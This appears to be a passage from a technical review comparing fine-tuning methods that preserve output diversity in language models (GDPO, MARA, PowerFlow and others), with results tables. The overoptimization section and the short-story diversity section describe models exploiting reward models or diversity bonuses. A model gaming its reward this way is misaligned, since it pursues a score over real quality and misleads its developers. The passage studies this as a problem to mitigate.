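GDPO was the most diverse at every temperature, but its lead over CPO was only about one point at 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 13 points at 1.0. From 0.8 to 1.0, GDPO's diversity rose by 19 points, while the next-largest rise, SLiC's, was about 8. At 1.0, GDPO may have begun to sample unlikely and less relevant text, which also increases the distance between embeddings.

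The quality results are consistent with this but inconclusive. GPT-4 judged GDPO's dialogue responses more helpful than the dataset's reference answers 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent for DPO. GDPO's standard error was 9 points, so the two methods could be equally good or far apart. GDPO did worse than the other methods on summaries. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the task's need for consistency.

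DPO was also sampled at higher temperatures to see whether it could match GDPO's diversity. At 1.5, its diversity reached only 50.8 and its win rate fell to 20.6 percent. But at 1.2, it had a diversity of 42.8 and a win rate of 46.7 percent. GDPO had about the same diversity at a temperature of 0.6, so comparing the two methods' win rates at those settings would be fairer.

PPO kept 94 percent of the supervised model's diversity, which is evidence against the idea that maximizing a learned reward destroys diversity. DPO kept only 65 percent. Both methods penalize distance from a reference model, so the gap must come from something other than the choice between sampling in proportion to reward and maximizing it.

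### MARA on chat prompts

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues tested mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) on open-ended chat. This method gives equal probability to all responses above a reward threshold. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the threshold was a high percentile of the scores in each batch.

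RLOO is a policy gradient method whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Each model wrote ten responses to every prompt in a separate set designed to test novelty, and a different reward model scored them. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten responses differ in substance. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the responses' embeddings, and n-gram diversity measures variety in short sequences of words.

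| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 | 0.413 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 | 0.497 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 | 0.514 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 | 0.543 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 | 0.568 |

MARA with the forward KL penalty gave the most distinct answers, but its lead of 0.6 over the base model could be due to chance, since the standard errors were about 0.25. GRPO gave almost as many distinct answers as the base model, so there was little collapse for MARA to correct.

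Every trained model had less semantic diversity but more n-gram diversity than the base model. These results can all be true at once if, for example, a model recommends five different books instead of four, in more varied words but always in the same tone and layout. The count of distinct answers would rise while the embeddings moved closer together. Which measure matters depends on whether the user wants different recommendations or different kinds of writing.

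The forward version's success is also weak evidence for MARA's theory, because the proof that all good responses get equal probability covers only the reverse KL penalty. Under the forward penalty, the same bonus overcorrects. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the optimum gives the rare answer B 83 percent of the probability and the common answer A 11 percent.

### Does matching reduce overoptimization?

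The training and held-out rewards in the MARA experiment hint at overoptimization, where the training reward keeps rising while true quality falls, although GX-Chen and colleagues don't present them that way. RLOO had the highest training reward but a lower held-out reward than either version of MARA, which suggests that RLOO was better at scoring well on its own reward model than at writing good responses.

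MARA has a plausible mechanism for this. A higher score brings no extra probability above the threshold, so there is less incentive to exploit a response that the reward model greatly overrates. The protection is incomplete because the threshold rises with the scores in each batch.

The evidence is still limited. The forward version beats RLOO on held-out reward by about two standard errors, and the reverse version by barely more than one. The two reward models come from the same developer, so they may share some errors. All the trained models beat the base model on held-out reward, so none shows overoptimization in the strict sense. A direct test would collect human ratings throughout training and check whether they start to fall later, or at a higher training reward, under matching than under maximization.

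### PowerFlow

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model and instead trains the model to match p ∝ π_ref^α, where π_ref is the model's original distribution. For creative writing, it uses an α below 1, which flattens the distribution and makes unlikely responses more probable, while for reasoning it uses an α above 1, which shifts probability toward responses that are already likely.

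PowerFlow trains with a version of trajectory balance that divides the whole residual by the response's length. Among responses of equal length, its target is therefore π_ref^α, and the learned constant adjusts the balance between short and long responses. FlowRL leaves its reward term undivided, which makes its target much sharper than intended.

For creative writing, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on 300 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. They then generated 30 responses to each of 200 new prompts, measured the distance between the responses' embeddings, and had a language model judge quality. The table compares PowerFlow with the original model at its normal sampling temperature of 0.8 and at 1.

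| Model | Diversity: normal | Higher temp. | PowerFlow | Quality: normal | Higher temp. | PowerFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.229 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.251 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.576 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.654 |

PowerFlow improved both diversity and quality on all four models. On the last two, however, raising the temperature increased diversity as much, so PowerFlow's advantage there was in quality. Another baseline, which prompts the model to write five responses at once and estimate their probabilities, was more diverse than PowerFlow on three of the four models but scored much lower on quality.

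These gains can't come from reaching the stated target, because matching it exactly would ruin the text. Suppose a model gives one sensible token 99.9 percent of the probability and spreads the other 0.1 percent evenly over 50,000 unsuitable ones. Taking square roots gives the sensible token a weight of about 1 and the others a combined weight of about 7.1, so the flattened distribution picks an unsuitable token 88 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues used a very low learning rate and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 during training, which probably kept the models far from that target.

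They attribute the benefit to typicality bias, reward models' tendency to favor text that is already common. Matching would reproduce this error. If a reward model adds β·log π_ref to a response's true reward, the anchored target becomes π_ref²·exp(r/β). Raising that to the power 0.5 gives π_ref·exp(r/2β), which removes the bias but also halves the influence of the true reward. The explanation is plausible, but the creative tests included no model that Chen and colleagues had trained on a learned reward, so the tests don't show whether matching such a reward would preserve creativity.

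### Creative writing and dialogue with a learned reward

Very little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to train a model to sample in proportion to a learned reward for creative writing or dialogue. Recent projects mostly maximize a reward, sometimes after adding a term for diversity. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model that explains its judgments of stories, then uses GRPO to raise the score. A baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) also uses GRPO but multiplies each response's quality score by a diversity score.

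A diversity bonus is easier to add to existing training code than a new loss, but it can create new ways for a model to raise its reward without producing more varied text. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, tone, style and the names that appear in stories. One version penalizes unusual numbers of names, because a model could otherwise raise its reward by changing how many names it uses.

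*MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, matches a distribution that a person specifies in advance. The user chooses how to categorize outputs and what share each category should have, as in the balanced biographies from early work on distributional control. The team found that GRPO concentrated its outputs on a single mode, and that entropy bonuses and higher sampling temperatures helped only to a limited extent, since they push toward uniform choices of tokens. MaD-RL works when someone can name the categories and decide the right proportions, as with synthetic data. But a writer may want varied responses to a story prompt precisely because nobody has listed the possibilities.
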